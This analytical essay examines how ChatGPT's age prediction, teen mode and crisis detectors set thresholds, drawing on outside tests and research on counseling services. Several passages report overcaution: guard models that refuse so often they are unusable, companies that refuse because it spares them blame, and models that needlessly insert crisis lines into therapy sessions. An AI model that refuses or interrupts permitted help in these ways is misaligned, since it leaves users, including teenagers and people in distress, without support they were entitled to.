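OpenAI announced in *Building towards age prediction* (September 2025) that ChatGPT would default to an under-18 experience whenever it was not confident about a user's age. OpenAI was rolling the system out in December 2025 and widened the rollout in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model estimates a user's age from how long the account has existed, when the user is active, how usage changes over time and what age the user gave. If the model estimates that the user may be under 18, ChatGPT reduces exposure to gore, dangerous challenges, depictions of self-harm, sexual or violent role-play, and content promoting extreme dieting.

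Neither that announcement nor the company's help page gives an error rate. The best-known figure comes from a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report. According to the summary in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, the system at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be about 12 million people. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* repeats the 12% without the words "at times", so it is unclear whether this was the typical rate or a temporary high. OpenAI may also have improved the model since then.

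There is no published rate for the opposite error, in which adults are classified as minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adult subscribers who found themselves in teen mode, some of whom said they would rather cancel than upload a selfie. These complaints show that the error occurs, but not how often. Even a low rate would affect many people, because ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. If about 900 million of them are adults and the age check misclassifies 5%, teen mode would contain 45 million adults alongside 88 million minors.

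Adults can leave teen mode by verifying their age through an outside company, Persona. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both, and that it deletes them within seven days. OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once they have verified it. Verification reduces the harm of a wrong prediction for people willing to do it, but it doesn't help those who object to handing over a photo of their face.

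Estimates of age from a face can also be wrong. In a 2024 evaluation, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that the best software's average error had fallen to 3.1 years, from 4.3 a decade earlier. If errors of that size follow a bell curve centered on the true age, the software would estimate about 40% of seventeen-year-olds to be 18 or over. A service can instead require an estimated age of at least 25, which would let through only about 2% of seventeen-year-olds but turn away 90% of twenty-year-olds, who would then need an ID.

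YouTube and Instagram also estimate ages, and TechRadar notes that both have had complaints from adults. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reports that Meta recently blocked more than 750,000 accounts in Australia, which bars under-16s from holding accounts on major social media platforms. Like a count of flagged messages, this figure doesn't measure accuracy, because it doesn't show what share of under-16s Meta caught or how many older users it blocked by mistake.

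### ChatGPT for Teens

In August 2026, OpenAI gathered its protections for users aged 13 to 17 into a single mode. It automatically places users in this mode if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI promised stricter safeguards, reminders that steer students toward guided study, and notifications to parents about eating disorders as well as self-harm.

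Twelve days before the launch, OpenAI had published test results for under-18 users for the first time. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the company's safety report on the models then being added to ChatGPT, states that teenagers get "more restrictive thresholds" than adults for sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders and age-restricted goods. These thresholds are policy rules about what the model may say, not cut-offs on a score. The figures below show how often answers to deliberately difficult prompts followed these rules.

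| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 72.5% | 86.5% |
| Sexual content | 96.2% | 97.1% |
| Eating disorders | 63.5% | 80.8% |
| Emotional reliance | 93.7% | 92.1% |
| Self-harm | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| Gore | 83.2% | 87.2% |

OpenAI points out that the test cases are too hard to represent ordinary use. It also found no statistically significant difference between the models, which is surprising given the 17-point gain on eating disorders. By a simple comparison of two proportions, that gain would fall short of significance only with about 50 test cases or fewer. The scores also count only unsafe answers, which is a more serious limitation. A model that refused every question from a teenager would score 100% in every row, because the table doesn't measure how often the models refuse harmless questions.

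### What Common Sense Media found

The most thorough outside test is Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published in October. Testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the August launch and half after it, and rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates. The organization's independence is not in obvious doubt, since it was criticizing a funder.

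ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play and generally did not supply methods of self-harm or plans for restrictive eating, and reviewers judged much of its advice clinically sound. It did less well at directing teenagers to help. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. On accounts registered to 13-year-olds, the responses to those 201 prompts changed as follows.

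| The response mentioned | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of these three | 77% | 74% |
| A trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

After the launch, ChatGPT missed about one in four cases where a teenager needed a referral. Hotline mentions fell from 63% to 3% for depression and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. ChatGPT also gave a crisis resource in response to 27 of the 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, though none called for one. Raising or lowering a single referral threshold could not fix both problems, because ChatGPT needs to give more referrals for some prompts and fewer for others.

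Teen mode may not have caused the fall in hotline mentions. Common Sense Media acknowledges that a change in the underlying model could explain some of the differences, and OpenAI began replacing ChatGPT's default models on August 6, during the first round of testing. In a separate OpenAI test of long simulated conversations, not specific to teenagers, the new model complied with OpenAI's self-harm rules 90.1% of the time, compared with 96.7% for the old one. OpenAI saw no such decline in live use. The sample is also modest. If the two rounds are treated as independent, the ten-point drop in hotline mentions has a margin of error of about nine points, and the three-point drop in referrals of any kind could easily be due to chance.

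OpenAI disputes the finding, saying its own larger-scale data show more hotline resources reaching under-18 users over the period (Fried, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says*). Both accounts could be right, since real teenagers do not raise subjects in the same proportions as the test prompts. No one can check this unless OpenAI publishes its figures by subject.

### Parent alerts and the age test

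To find out what triggers an alert to parents, Common Sense Media created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent. Testers posing as teenagers explicitly disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour, but none of these conversations triggered an alert. The wider tests, which ran for weeks, produced four alerts. Two came before the launch, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, on an account that had sent 541 prompts warranting a crisis resource. The other two came after the launch, on an account that had sent 251 such prompts. Both arrived within an hour of testing on the subject, and neither gave the time of the conversation.

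The testers concluded that alerts depend on a history of troubling conversations rather than on how serious any one message is. OpenAI said instead that a parent's and a teenager's accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. Common Sense Media replied that some of its new accounts had passed that point, but did not say how many. The test can't show which explanation is right, because the accounts that produced alerts had been linked longer and also had longer histories. If six of the new accounts had been linked long enough, for example, the absence of alerts would still be compatible with a catch rate as high as 39%.

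A service can deliberately set a high threshold for alerts. OpenAI promises notifications only in "limited high-risk situations", and with so many teenagers using the service, even a small false-positive rate would frighten many families. Common Sense Media compares ChatGPT unfavorably with mental health apps for teenagers, which called a parent within 15 minutes of similar disclosures. Crises are probably far more common among those apps' users, so a smaller share of their alerts would be false alarms. The risk of false alarms would explain why ChatGPT doesn't alert parents to ambiguous remarks, but it is a weaker excuse when the remarks are repeated and explicit.

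Alerting a parent can also be the wrong response to a correct flag. One of the test characters was a 14-year-old living with an abusive father, and telling him might put her in more danger. In the cost matrix, $C_{TP}$ may then exceed $C_{FN}$, in which case no threshold makes the alert worthwhile. A hotline or a trained reviewer could still help.

Alerts don't reach families who have not linked their accounts. Torney and Radesky argue in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, written for Common Sense Media at the launch, that parental controls fail most families because people don't understand or adopt them. If a fifth of teenagers had a linked parent, a detector that caught 95% of the cases that warranted an alert would lead to one in only 19% of them.

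In a separate test of the age gate, testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They talked about puberty, middle school and homework, and eventually said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but the accounts stayed in adult mode. OpenAI told Fried that it relies on several signals instead of accepting a stated age, that a prediction can take up to two weeks, and that users get some added protection in the meantime. The test was too short to show that this process fails, but it does show that a child can spend a week in adult mode, or in something between the adult and minor settings.

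That temporary protection resembles the blended setting calculated above, with a filter stricter than the adult one for people whose age is uncertain. It is also weaker than OpenAI's January promise to default to the safer experience when it has incomplete information, as is the case with a week-old account.

### Homework limits

Common Sense Media gave ChatGPT 40 assignments on each of two accounts, one registered to a 13-year-old and one to a 17-year-old. With guided study off, a reminder encouraging its use appeared in 91% of runs after the launch. ChatGPT completed the assignment in all 80 of the post-launch runs, compared with about 80% before. With guided study on, a pop-up offering the finished answer appeared in 43% of responses for the younger account and 90% for the older.

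OpenAI confirmed to Fried that it deliberately lets students leave guided study, even during hours a parent has set, because it had consulted teenagers and education experts and wanted a flexible tool. The two organizations therefore disagree more about what should happen after a flag than about detection. The reminder already appears 91% of the time, so lowering its threshold would achieve almost nothing. Stopping ChatGPT from doing the homework would require changing the response to a flag.

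OpenAI has released newer models since the test. It reports that GPT-6 Astra applies limits for under-18 users more consistently than GPT-5.6 Sol and, for users in general, gives safer answers to harmful requests while refusing fewer harmless ones.

### Why a miss costs more for a minor

The argument for a higher cost ratio starts from adolescent development. OpenAI explains its restrictions by citing known differences between teenagers and adults in risk perception, impulse control, peer influence and emotional regulation. Jenny Radesky, a pediatrician who advises Common Sense Media's institute, says in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) that teenagers are more sensitive to chatbots that talk like friends, because feeling understood and belonging are especially rewarding at that age. A survey cited by TechRepublic found that a third of teenagers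 who use AI companions had at least once chosen one over a person for an important or serious conversation.

This supports a higher cost ratio for minors than for adults, but does not establish how much higher. None of these sources measures how much more damage a missed message does to a 14-year-old than to a 40-year-old. The first principle in OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) is to put teen safety first, even when it conflicts with other goals, but OpenAI has not published a cost ratio to go with it.

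### Why a false positive does too

A false positive can also harm a teenager more than an adult. An adult who is refused an answer about contraception can ask a doctor or search elsewhere, but a 14-year-old may have no private way to see a doctor and may take the refusal as a sign that the question was shameful. A child who tries to describe abuse at home faces similar risks if the filter mistakes the message for sexual or violent content. *CR4T* (2026), which introduces a system that rewrites unsuitable answers instead of refusing, warns that refusals may discourage adolescents from seeking help. *SaplingGuard* (2026), which presents another guardrail for adolescents, cites evidence that models refuse harmless requests because they look dangerous, but leaves the wider balance between safety and usefulness to future work.

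Rare but serious false positives have a surprisingly large effect on the threshold. The ratio of 500 for minors treats every false positive as a blocked homework question. Suppose a fraction $f$ of them are blocked disclosures of abuse, each as bad as a miss. The average false positive then costs $1+499f$, and the ratio becomes

$$r=\frac{500}{1+499f}$$

STRICT is the best setting for minors only if the ratio is at least 400. The ratio falls below that when about one false positive in 2,000 is a blocked disclosure. STRICT wrongly flags 4,995 messages in every 100,000, so three blocked disclosures among them would make MIDDLE the better choice. If one false positive in 100 is a blocked disclosure, the ratio drops to 83, and STRICT is clearly too strict.

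A deployer can keep the low threshold if it changes what happens when a message is flagged. If the filter responds to a possible disclosure of abuse with a gentle answer and the name of someone who can help, an unnecessary flag does little harm. Deployers can also have reviewers read a sample of blocked messages from minors and count how many asked for help or health information. The count needs to be accurate to a fraction of a percent, so a sample of 20 or 50 messages would be too small.

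### One setting for ages 13 to 17

Most of these arguments apply more strongly at 13 than at 17. Earlier research by Common Sense Media, reported by KPUG, found that 13- and 14-year-olds were significantly more likely than older teenagers to trust a chatbot's advice. The American Psychological Association, which reviewed a draft of OpenAI's principles, asked developers for a "more protective approach for younger users". But a 17-year-old may within months need frank information about sex, alcohol or driving.

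Suppose a miss is 800 times as bad as a false positive at 13 and 200 times as bad at 17. A service that averages the two gets 500 and gives all minors STRICT. That suits the 13-year-old, but for the 17-year-old the total harm from errors is 5,995 per 100,000 messages under STRICT and 3,999 under MIDDLE, so the shared setting makes it 50% greater than necessary. When the user turns 18, the ratio drops from 500 to 20, although the user has hardly changed.

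ChatGPT appears to use the same setting for 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds. Common Sense Media compared accounts registered to each age and detected no difference in language, complexity or subjects. On matched mental health prompts, the average reading level of the answers rose after the launch from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade. That makes them harder for younger users to follow, and an answer a 13-year-old can't follow is little help in an emergency.

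A service could use a middle setting for users who say they are 16 or 17 and whose behavior fits, and keep STRICT for younger or doubtful cases. The best argument for using a single setting for all minors is that the age check can't reliably tell their ages apart. With an average error of three years, separating 14 from 16 is no easier than separating 17 from 19. But a service doesn't have to predict the age of someone who has already given it. Mistakes between two teen settings would also do less harm than mistakes between a teen setting and the adult one, because the two teen settings would be more alike.

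### Guard models for young users

All of this assumes that the filter can recognize what harms teenagers. *YouthSafe* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested that with a dataset of 12,449 short exchanges between young people and chatbots. 3,999 of them came from conversations that 15 people aged 13 to 21 agreed to share, and the researchers generated the rest with a language model. The labels cover familiar harms such as sexual content and subtler ones such as emotional overreliance and a chatbot encouraging a user to cross someone's boundaries.

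Existing guard models did poorly, with F1 scores ranging from 0.09 for OpenAI's moderation service to 0.73 for Aegis, an openly available model. YouthSafe, which the researchers trained on part of their own dataset, scored 0.88, with a precision of 88% and a catch rate of 89%. Some of its advantage comes from learning the researchers' definitions. OpenAI's service has no category for relying too heavily on a chatbot for relationship advice, so its low score mostly reflects a different policy.

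Yu and colleagues labeled 918 of the 3,999 real exchanges unsafe, or 23%. The fifteen volunteers are not a representative sample, but under such broad definitions the base rate is probably far above the 0.1% in the running example. A service that blocked everything in these categories would interrupt nearly a quarter of the exchanges. Break reminders or a change of tone would be more proportionate for most of them, with blocking kept for the most serious categories.

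For those rarer categories, YouthSafe's precision would be much lower. If the test data had the same 23% share of unsafe exchanges, the published figures imply a false-positive rate of about 3.6%. At a base rate of 1%, about one flag in five would then be correct. If half of the test data was unsafe, the implied false-positive rate is 12%, and about one flag in fourteen would be correct at the same base rate.

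When OpenAI released its ready-made teen policies for general guard models, it warned that even experienced teams struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules, which can lead to gaps in protection or "overly broad filtering". It published no error rates for the policies.

### What the law penalizes

Child-safety laws mostly push services toward stricter settings, but they apply at different stages. Australia's minimum-age law, in effect since December 2025, requires social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. That lowers the probability at which a platform should treat someone as underage. The law also forbids platforms to make government ID the only way to prove age, which slightly favors a higher one. Since July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required services that allow pornography or content promoting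 suicide, self-harm or eating disorders to use highly effective age checks to keep children from it. Services must also have regard to freedom of expression, a much vaguer duty.

California's SB 243, in effect since January 2026, covers companion chatbots and defines them broadly enough that general assistants may qualify. Operators must maintain a protocol for suicidal users of any age, including referrals to crisis services. This requirement favors a low threshold for showing a helpline. For users they know to be minors, operators must also give break reminders at least every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

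Because those extra duties depend on what the operator knows, the law encourages a stricter filter once the age check has identified a minor, but it also gives the operator a reason not to look too closely at who is a minor. COPPA, the main federal law on children's privacy, has a similar effect. It requires a general-audience service to get parental consent before collecting personal data from a child it actually knows to be under 13, so learning that a user is 12 creates an obligation.

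## Counseling: when an alert and a refusal have different costs

Talk of suicide, self-harm or violence is ordinary in counseling. If a service raises a single threshold to let such talk through, it may also miss a client who plans to act tonight.

In the earlier cost calculation, a helpline prompt was worthwhile once the chance of danger reached 4.8%, but a refusal was worthwhile only from 67%. One score can therefore trigger several actions, each with its own threshold.

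| Action | Cost if the person is not in danger | Cost of not acting if the person is |
|---|---|---|
| Show a helpline | The user sees an irrelevant notice | The user may not know where to turn |
| Change how the model replies | The user gets slower, stiffer or off-topic answers | The model carries on as though nothing were wrong |
| Send to a clinician | A clinician loses a few minutes, and a stranger reads a private message | Help comes late or not at all |
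| Tell a parent | A teenager loses privacy and perhaps trust, and the family is frightened | The parent cannot keep watch |
| Call emergency services | The user may face police at the door or an unwanted hospital visit | Nobody reaches the user in time |
| Refuse to continue | The user loses the conversation | The model may go on making matters worse |

The company pays for the clinician's time, but users and their families bear most of the other consequences. A refusal costs the company almost nothing and may protect it from blame, so a company that considers only the consequences for itself will refuse too often.

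### A threshold for each action

Suppose that leaving someone in danger without help does 100 units of harm, and that a helpline notice alone removes only a fifth of that harm. The figures below are illustrative. The last two columns give the probability of danger at which each action becomes the best choice for a teenage user.

| Action | Cost, in danger | Cost, not in danger | Clinician on call | No clinician |
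|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Show a helpline | 80 | 0.2 | 1% | 1% |
| Also change the reply | 60 | 1 | 4% | 4% |
| Send to a clinician | 20 | 5 | 9% | – |
| Tell a parent | 40 | 15 | never | 41% |
| Call emergency services | 10 | 50 | 82% | 54% |
| Refuse to continue | 90 | 10 | never | never |

Each threshold comes from comparing an action with the next milder one. Sending a message to a clinician is 4 units worse than changing the reply if the person is safe, and 40 units better if the person is in danger, so it is worthwhile when the probability of danger is at least 4/(4 + 40), or about 9%.

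As in the earlier calculation, a service that can show a helpline should never refuse to continue the conversation. The model can decline to describe a method of suicide and keep talking to the person who asked.

Without a clinician, the threshold for calling emergency services falls from 82% to 54%, because no milder response does enough good. Nearly half of the calls made right at that threshold would be about people who were not in danger. For an adult, with no parent to tell, the threshold is about 50%. A service that employs clinicians can therefore help sooner and wait for stronger evidence before calling the police.

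The system also needs separate scores for different kinds of danger. *MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes self-harm from harm to others because clinicians have different duties in the two cases. A credible threat against an identifiable person can create a duty to protect that person, and signs of child abuse can create a duty to report. Where the law requires a report, the service cannot set the reporting threshold by weighing costs.

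### How a telehealth service chose its threshold

Patients of Cerebral, an American telehealth company, write to their care teams about anything from appointments to suicidal thoughts, and responses used to take more than nine hours on average. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes the detector that Cerebral built to find urgent messages. It looks for any of 275 words and phrases common in crisis messages, and a simple statistical model then scores the messages that contain one. Crisis specialists read every message the detector flags.

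To set the threshold, the team asked six people (clinicians, business leaders and data scientists, but no patients) how many false alarms they would review to avoid missing one crisis. After discussing the answers, the team settled on 20, which gives a threshold of 4.8% if the scores are true probabilities.

In October 2022, patients sent 102,471 messages, of which 0.55% were crisis messages. The detector caught 97.5% of these, and 66% of its flags were correct. It raised about 27 flags a day, nine of them false. Specialists assessed flagged messages in a median of 8 to 13 minutes, depending on the day. The paper's 3% false-positive rate covers only messages that passed the keyword filter. The rate across all harmless messages was about 0.3%.

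These results are unusually good for live use, but the true catch rate may be lower because the team counted a miss only if staff noticed the crisis in another way. The comparison with the earlier nine hours had no control group, and it measured how fast staff responded, not whether fewer patients came to harm.

The threshold is harder to explain. The team chose a cut-off of 0.01 instead of 0.048 because it minimized cost on the labeled data. A third of those messages were crises, a higher share than in live use, so the live scores were too high. By the published calibration figures, a message with a true risk of 4.8% would have scored about 0.16. A cut-off of 0.01 would then imply that a miss is roughly 340 times as bad as a false alarm. It is also unclear whether 0.01 was the cut-off in use. The median score of harmless messages that month was 0.019, so a cut-off of 0.01 should have flagged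 over half of those that reached the model, but only 3% were flagged.

Cerebral could set a low threshold because a false alarm took a little of a specialist's time and the patient never saw it. Missing a crisis message was also less serious than it would be in a chatbot, since staff eventually read every message. Crisis Text Line, an American counseling service, uses a model to move high-risk texters up the queue. According to Swaminathan and colleagues, this cut those texters' median wait from 8 minutes to 3. A false positive makes other texters wait slightly longer.

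### How common crisis talk is

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That was 1.2 million of the 800 million people then using ChatGPT each week, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. It warned that these estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

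The rate was about ten times higher among Cerebral's messages. Clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 1% of conversations with the mental health chatbot Ash. The definitions differ, but all these figures are well below the 5% assumed for counseling in the running example. At 1%, if a miss is 20 times as bad as a needless helpline prompt, MIDDLE replaces STRICT as the best setting. STRICT becomes best again only if a miss is at least 40 times as bad, which is plausible for a prompt that users can easily ignore.

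### One message or a whole conversation

A base rate also depends on whether the service counts messages or conversations. Farinhas and colleagues asked psychologists to play patients in chats with a counseling model, and other psychologists labeled each message. 3.7% of the messages showed a risk that called for action, but 25.4% of the conversations contained at least one such message. The psychologists playing patients were told to produce both high-risk and low-risk conversations, so neither figure estimates how common risk is in real use.

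False alarms accumulate in the same way. If a detector wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless messages and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless conversation of $n$ messages is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

Farinhas and colleagues report how many harmless messages each guard model flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the risky ones. The last column is based on the average conversation length of about 17 user messages.

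| Guard model | Harmless messages flagged | Harmless conversations flagged at least once |
|---|---|---|
| MindGuard 8B | 5.4% | 61% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 8.8% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 13.3% | 91% |

In practice, errors cluster, because a client who uses dark metaphors will probably use several. The true shares of conversations interrupted would therefore be lower. The test also contained only about 42 risky messages, too few to estimate a 95% catch rate precisely. Even so, a detector that seems accurate on single messages could interrupt most conversations in a counseling service. To keep false alarms to 5% of conversations this long, it could flag no more than 0.3% of harmless messages.

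The chance of catching a risky conversation also rises with each risky message. The risky conversations contained two or three such messages on average. A detector that caught 80% of risky messages would catch 96% of the conversations with two, if its errors were independent. A service that can safely wait for a second message can therefore use a higher threshold for each message than it would if it saw only one. Waiting isn't safe when a user announces a plan and logs off.

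Scoring a conversation as a whole is different from adding up alarms on single messages, because the meaning of a message depends on what came before it. "I'll be fine after tonight" is reassuring if the user has been talking about an exam, but alarming if they have just said goodbye. The system tested in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* reads each new message together with everything before it, and a reasoning model checks any flag before the chatbot changes its reply. Its false-positive rate was 2% on single prompts, 6% on single Reddit posts and 15% on 662 simulated conversations, where it caught 92% of those with risk. Three quarters of the simulated conversations contained risk. If only 1% did and the error rates stayed the same, about one flag in 17 would be correct.

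The five psychologists who labeled the simulated conversations largely agreed on which ones contained risk, but less on which message revealed it. When they picked different messages, the messages were two turns apart on average. A test that accepts a flag only on one exact message would therefore count some reasonable judgments as errors. A service should instead measure how many risky conversations it catches and how long it takes to catch them, then decide how much delay is acceptable for each action.

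### When clinicians cannot read every alert

In the audit of Ash by Stamatis and colleagues, repeated checks also flagged more conversations than clinicians could keep reviewing. A language model judged each conversation four times, and in September 2025 one positive verdict was enough to flag it. Clinicians read the 276 flagged conversations that Ash's own safety classifier had not flagged, and 45 of them contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm. To reduce the workload, the team required three positive verdicts out of four in December. The queue fell to 68 conversations, 35 of which contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

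The stricter rule seems to have missed few real failures. The September audit found three conversations in which a user mentioned self-harm and received no crisis resources, and all three had at least three positive verdicts. None of the 318 conversations with only one or two positive verdicts was a failure of this kind. Requiring the verdicts to agree therefore removed false alarms that came from asking the same question four times.

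Ash separates alerting from replying more clearly than most services. Its classifier triggers a banner with crisis resources and closer monitoring of the chatbot's replies for up to five turns. The chatbot generates its replies independently, so a user who mentions a past suicide attempt may see the banner while the conversation continues as before. Each layer can also catch cases the other misses. The classifier missed 80 of the conversations that clinicians confirmed, but the chatbot had offered crisis resources in 77 of those 80.

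One of the three failures shows why counting hotline mentions is a weak measure. The user wrote that the conversation had made the urge to self-harm go away. The audit counted the exchange as a failure because the chatbot gave no hotline, although the user had received crisis resources a week earlier.

### Predicting an attempt

Detecting that a message expresses suicidal thoughts is much easier than predicting whether the writer will attempt suicide. Health services have tried to predict suicide attempts for decades, usually from medical records. Nielssen, Wallace and Large (2017), in *Pokorny's complaint*, cite a 1983 study in which 96.3% of the high-risk predictions were wrong and more than half of the suicides were among patients rated low-risk. They argue that later studies had similar results, and that services should offer a good standard of care to every patient instead of sorting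 patients by risk.

The systematic review *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019) reached a similar result for newer models. Most ranked patients well, but their accuracy in predicting future events was 1% or less, according to the summary in *Developing a risk prediction model for death at first suicide attempt*. *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals* reports that guidelines in England, Australia and New Zealand now advise against using risk assessments to predict suicide or guide care.

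Whether 1% is too low depends on what the service does next. Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, in *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, calculated the precision at which acting on a prediction would be worth its cost in American primary care. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* gives the results for a model that wrongly flags 5% of patients:

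| Action | Precision needed, attempts | Precision needed, deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Safety planning and telephone calls | 0.8% | 0.07% |
| Cognitive behavioral therapy | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The first figure means that it is worth phoning about 124 patients who would not attempt suicide to reach one who would. For therapy, the number is about 58. These ratios are based on estimates of the interventions' costs and effects, so they are more reliable than a survey of six colleagues, but they don't include any harm from wrongly labeling someone a suicide risk.

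Some models predict suicide attempts well enough to justify offering help to the patients they flag. In *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, the top 5% of risk scores at mental health visits accounted for 43% of later attempts. Of the patients in that group, 5.4% attempted suicide within 90 days and 0.26% died by it. In a similar study, *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, the top 1% of scores had a precision of 10–11% but caught only 16–18% of attempts. Both samples had nearly the same rate of attempts. If the results are comparable, about 4% of the patients added by widening the cut-off from 1% to 5% would attempt suicide, which is still enough to justify a phone call or a course of therapy.

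*Pokorny's complaint* still offers a strong objection to using a low score to withhold care. If half of the deaths occur among people who score below the threshold, nobody below it should lose anything they would otherwise have had. A chatbot's equivalent of universal care is a helpline link that is always visible, which sets the threshold for the least burdensome action at zero.

Sending a case to a clinician doesn't solve the prediction problem either. In a study of 1,818 patients (*Prediction of suicide attempts using clinician assessment, patient self-report*), clinicians' own judgment predicted attempts little better than chance. Clinicians' advantage is that they can ask questions, make a safety plan and follow up.

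### When the alert changes the reply

A false positive that alters the model's answer can disrupt treatment. In prolonged exposure, a therapy for post-traumatic stress, the patient relives a memory in detail until it becomes less frightening. Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues tested four models on 250 simulated moments from such sessions in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026). The models often told patients that they were safe or directed their attention to the room, which interrupts the exposure. In 274 cases, judges objected that a model had inappropriately brought up a crisis line or emergency services.

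The judges were language models, and they often disagreed about whether a reply was appropriate. The difference between the models tested is more useful. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite accounted for 139 of the 274 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for two. The harm from needless changes of reply therefore depends on the model, and a deployer can reduce it by choosing one that takes account of the setting.

Changing the chatbot's reply after a flag can also help the user. In the simulated conversations of *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, once a flag was confirmed, the chatbot received instructions based on clinical protocols, such as to ask about suicidal thoughts and help make a safety plan. Based on psychologists' ratings, the estimated share of proper responses rose from 63% to 89% for GPT-5-chat and from 28% to 88% for the open model Qwen3.5-27B, while excessive responses hardly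 increased. OpenAI uses a milder version, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). It began routing some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model that follows safety rules more consistently. Routing a conversation unnecessarily does little harm, so the threshold can be very low.

Asking someone directly whether they are thinking about suicide is especially useful when their score is in the middle of the scale. *MHDash* (2026), a benchmark of mental health dialogue, found that models missed moderate risk much more often than extreme cases. A service that acts only on high scores will overlook many people at moderate risk, but calling an ambulance for all of them will do a great deal of harm. Asking the question carries little risk and makes the next score more informative.

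Full refusal is the hardest response to justify. In *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, Zhang and Ren describe guard models, such as a self-harm detector, that did reasonably well on benchmarks but caused so many false refusals in open deployment that they were almost unusable. The mental health provider SonderMind (2026) shows resources and continues the conversation when a user discloses something but is not in active crisis, and uses a fixed block for high-risk situations. A block may be safer than anything the model would improvise if it connects the user to a person, but one that only ends the conversation leaves the users in most danger without help.

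### Whether alerts teach people to keep quiet

The main argument against a very low threshold is that needless alerts and refusals will make people stop confiding. Farinhas and colleagues warn that treating all distress as unsafe makes people less willing to disclose it, and that cutting them off can feed a cycle of shame and silence. This is plausible, but their experiments did not measure it. *Psychiatry in the Digital Age* notes that patients often conceal or deny suicidal thoughts before an attempt, but this does not show that alerts cause them to do so.

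The evidence for low thresholds is more concrete, but it also doesn't cover the outcome that matters. Cerebral and Crisis Text Line measured waiting times. The psychologists who rated the simulated conversations found that the safety system left rapport unchanged with GPT-5-chat and slightly improved it with Qwen, but the patients were language models, which can't lose trust in a service and stay away.

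Even a small effect on disclosure would limit how low the threshold should go. Suppose that a fraction $h$ of false positives lead someone to hide a later crisis that the service would otherwise have caught. Each false positive then carries a share of a future miss, and the cost ratio falls from $r$ to

$$r'=\frac{r}{1+rh}$$

However large $r$ is, $r'$ stays below $1/h$. If one needless alert in 100 causes a later miss, a miss can't count as more than 100 false positives, because 100 false positives cause one miss on average. The threshold should therefore be at least about 1%. For a quiet banner, $h$ may be close to zero, but for a call to a parent or the police it could be far higher. If $h$ is one in ten, the threshold should be at least 9%, even for someone who would accept any number of false positives to prevent a death.

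A service's ordinary statistics will not show this harm. Users who hide a crisis are not counted as misses, so the measured catch rate stays the same and the base rate appears to fall. To detect the effect, a service could compare users who scored just above and just below the threshold for a banner, as Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did for comment deletion on Facebook. It would have to ask both groups later how they are doing, since someone who stops mentioning self-harm may have recovered or may have learned to avoid the subject.

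People are also less likely to discuss suicidal thoughts when nobody raises the subject directly, according to *Association Between Suicide-Related Outcomes and Primary Care Outpatient Visits*, a review of 15 studies. A flag could therefore increase disclosure if it leads to a calm question, but it reduces disclosure if it leads to a scripted refusal.

### Self-harm monitoring in schools

Some schools use software that scans what students write on school accounts and devices and alerts staff to signs of self-harm. The technology resembles Cerebral's, but students may not expect an adult to read a poem or a private note to a friend, whereas patients who write to a care team expect a clinician to read the message. The adult who reads a student's writing may also have the power to discipline the student or call home.

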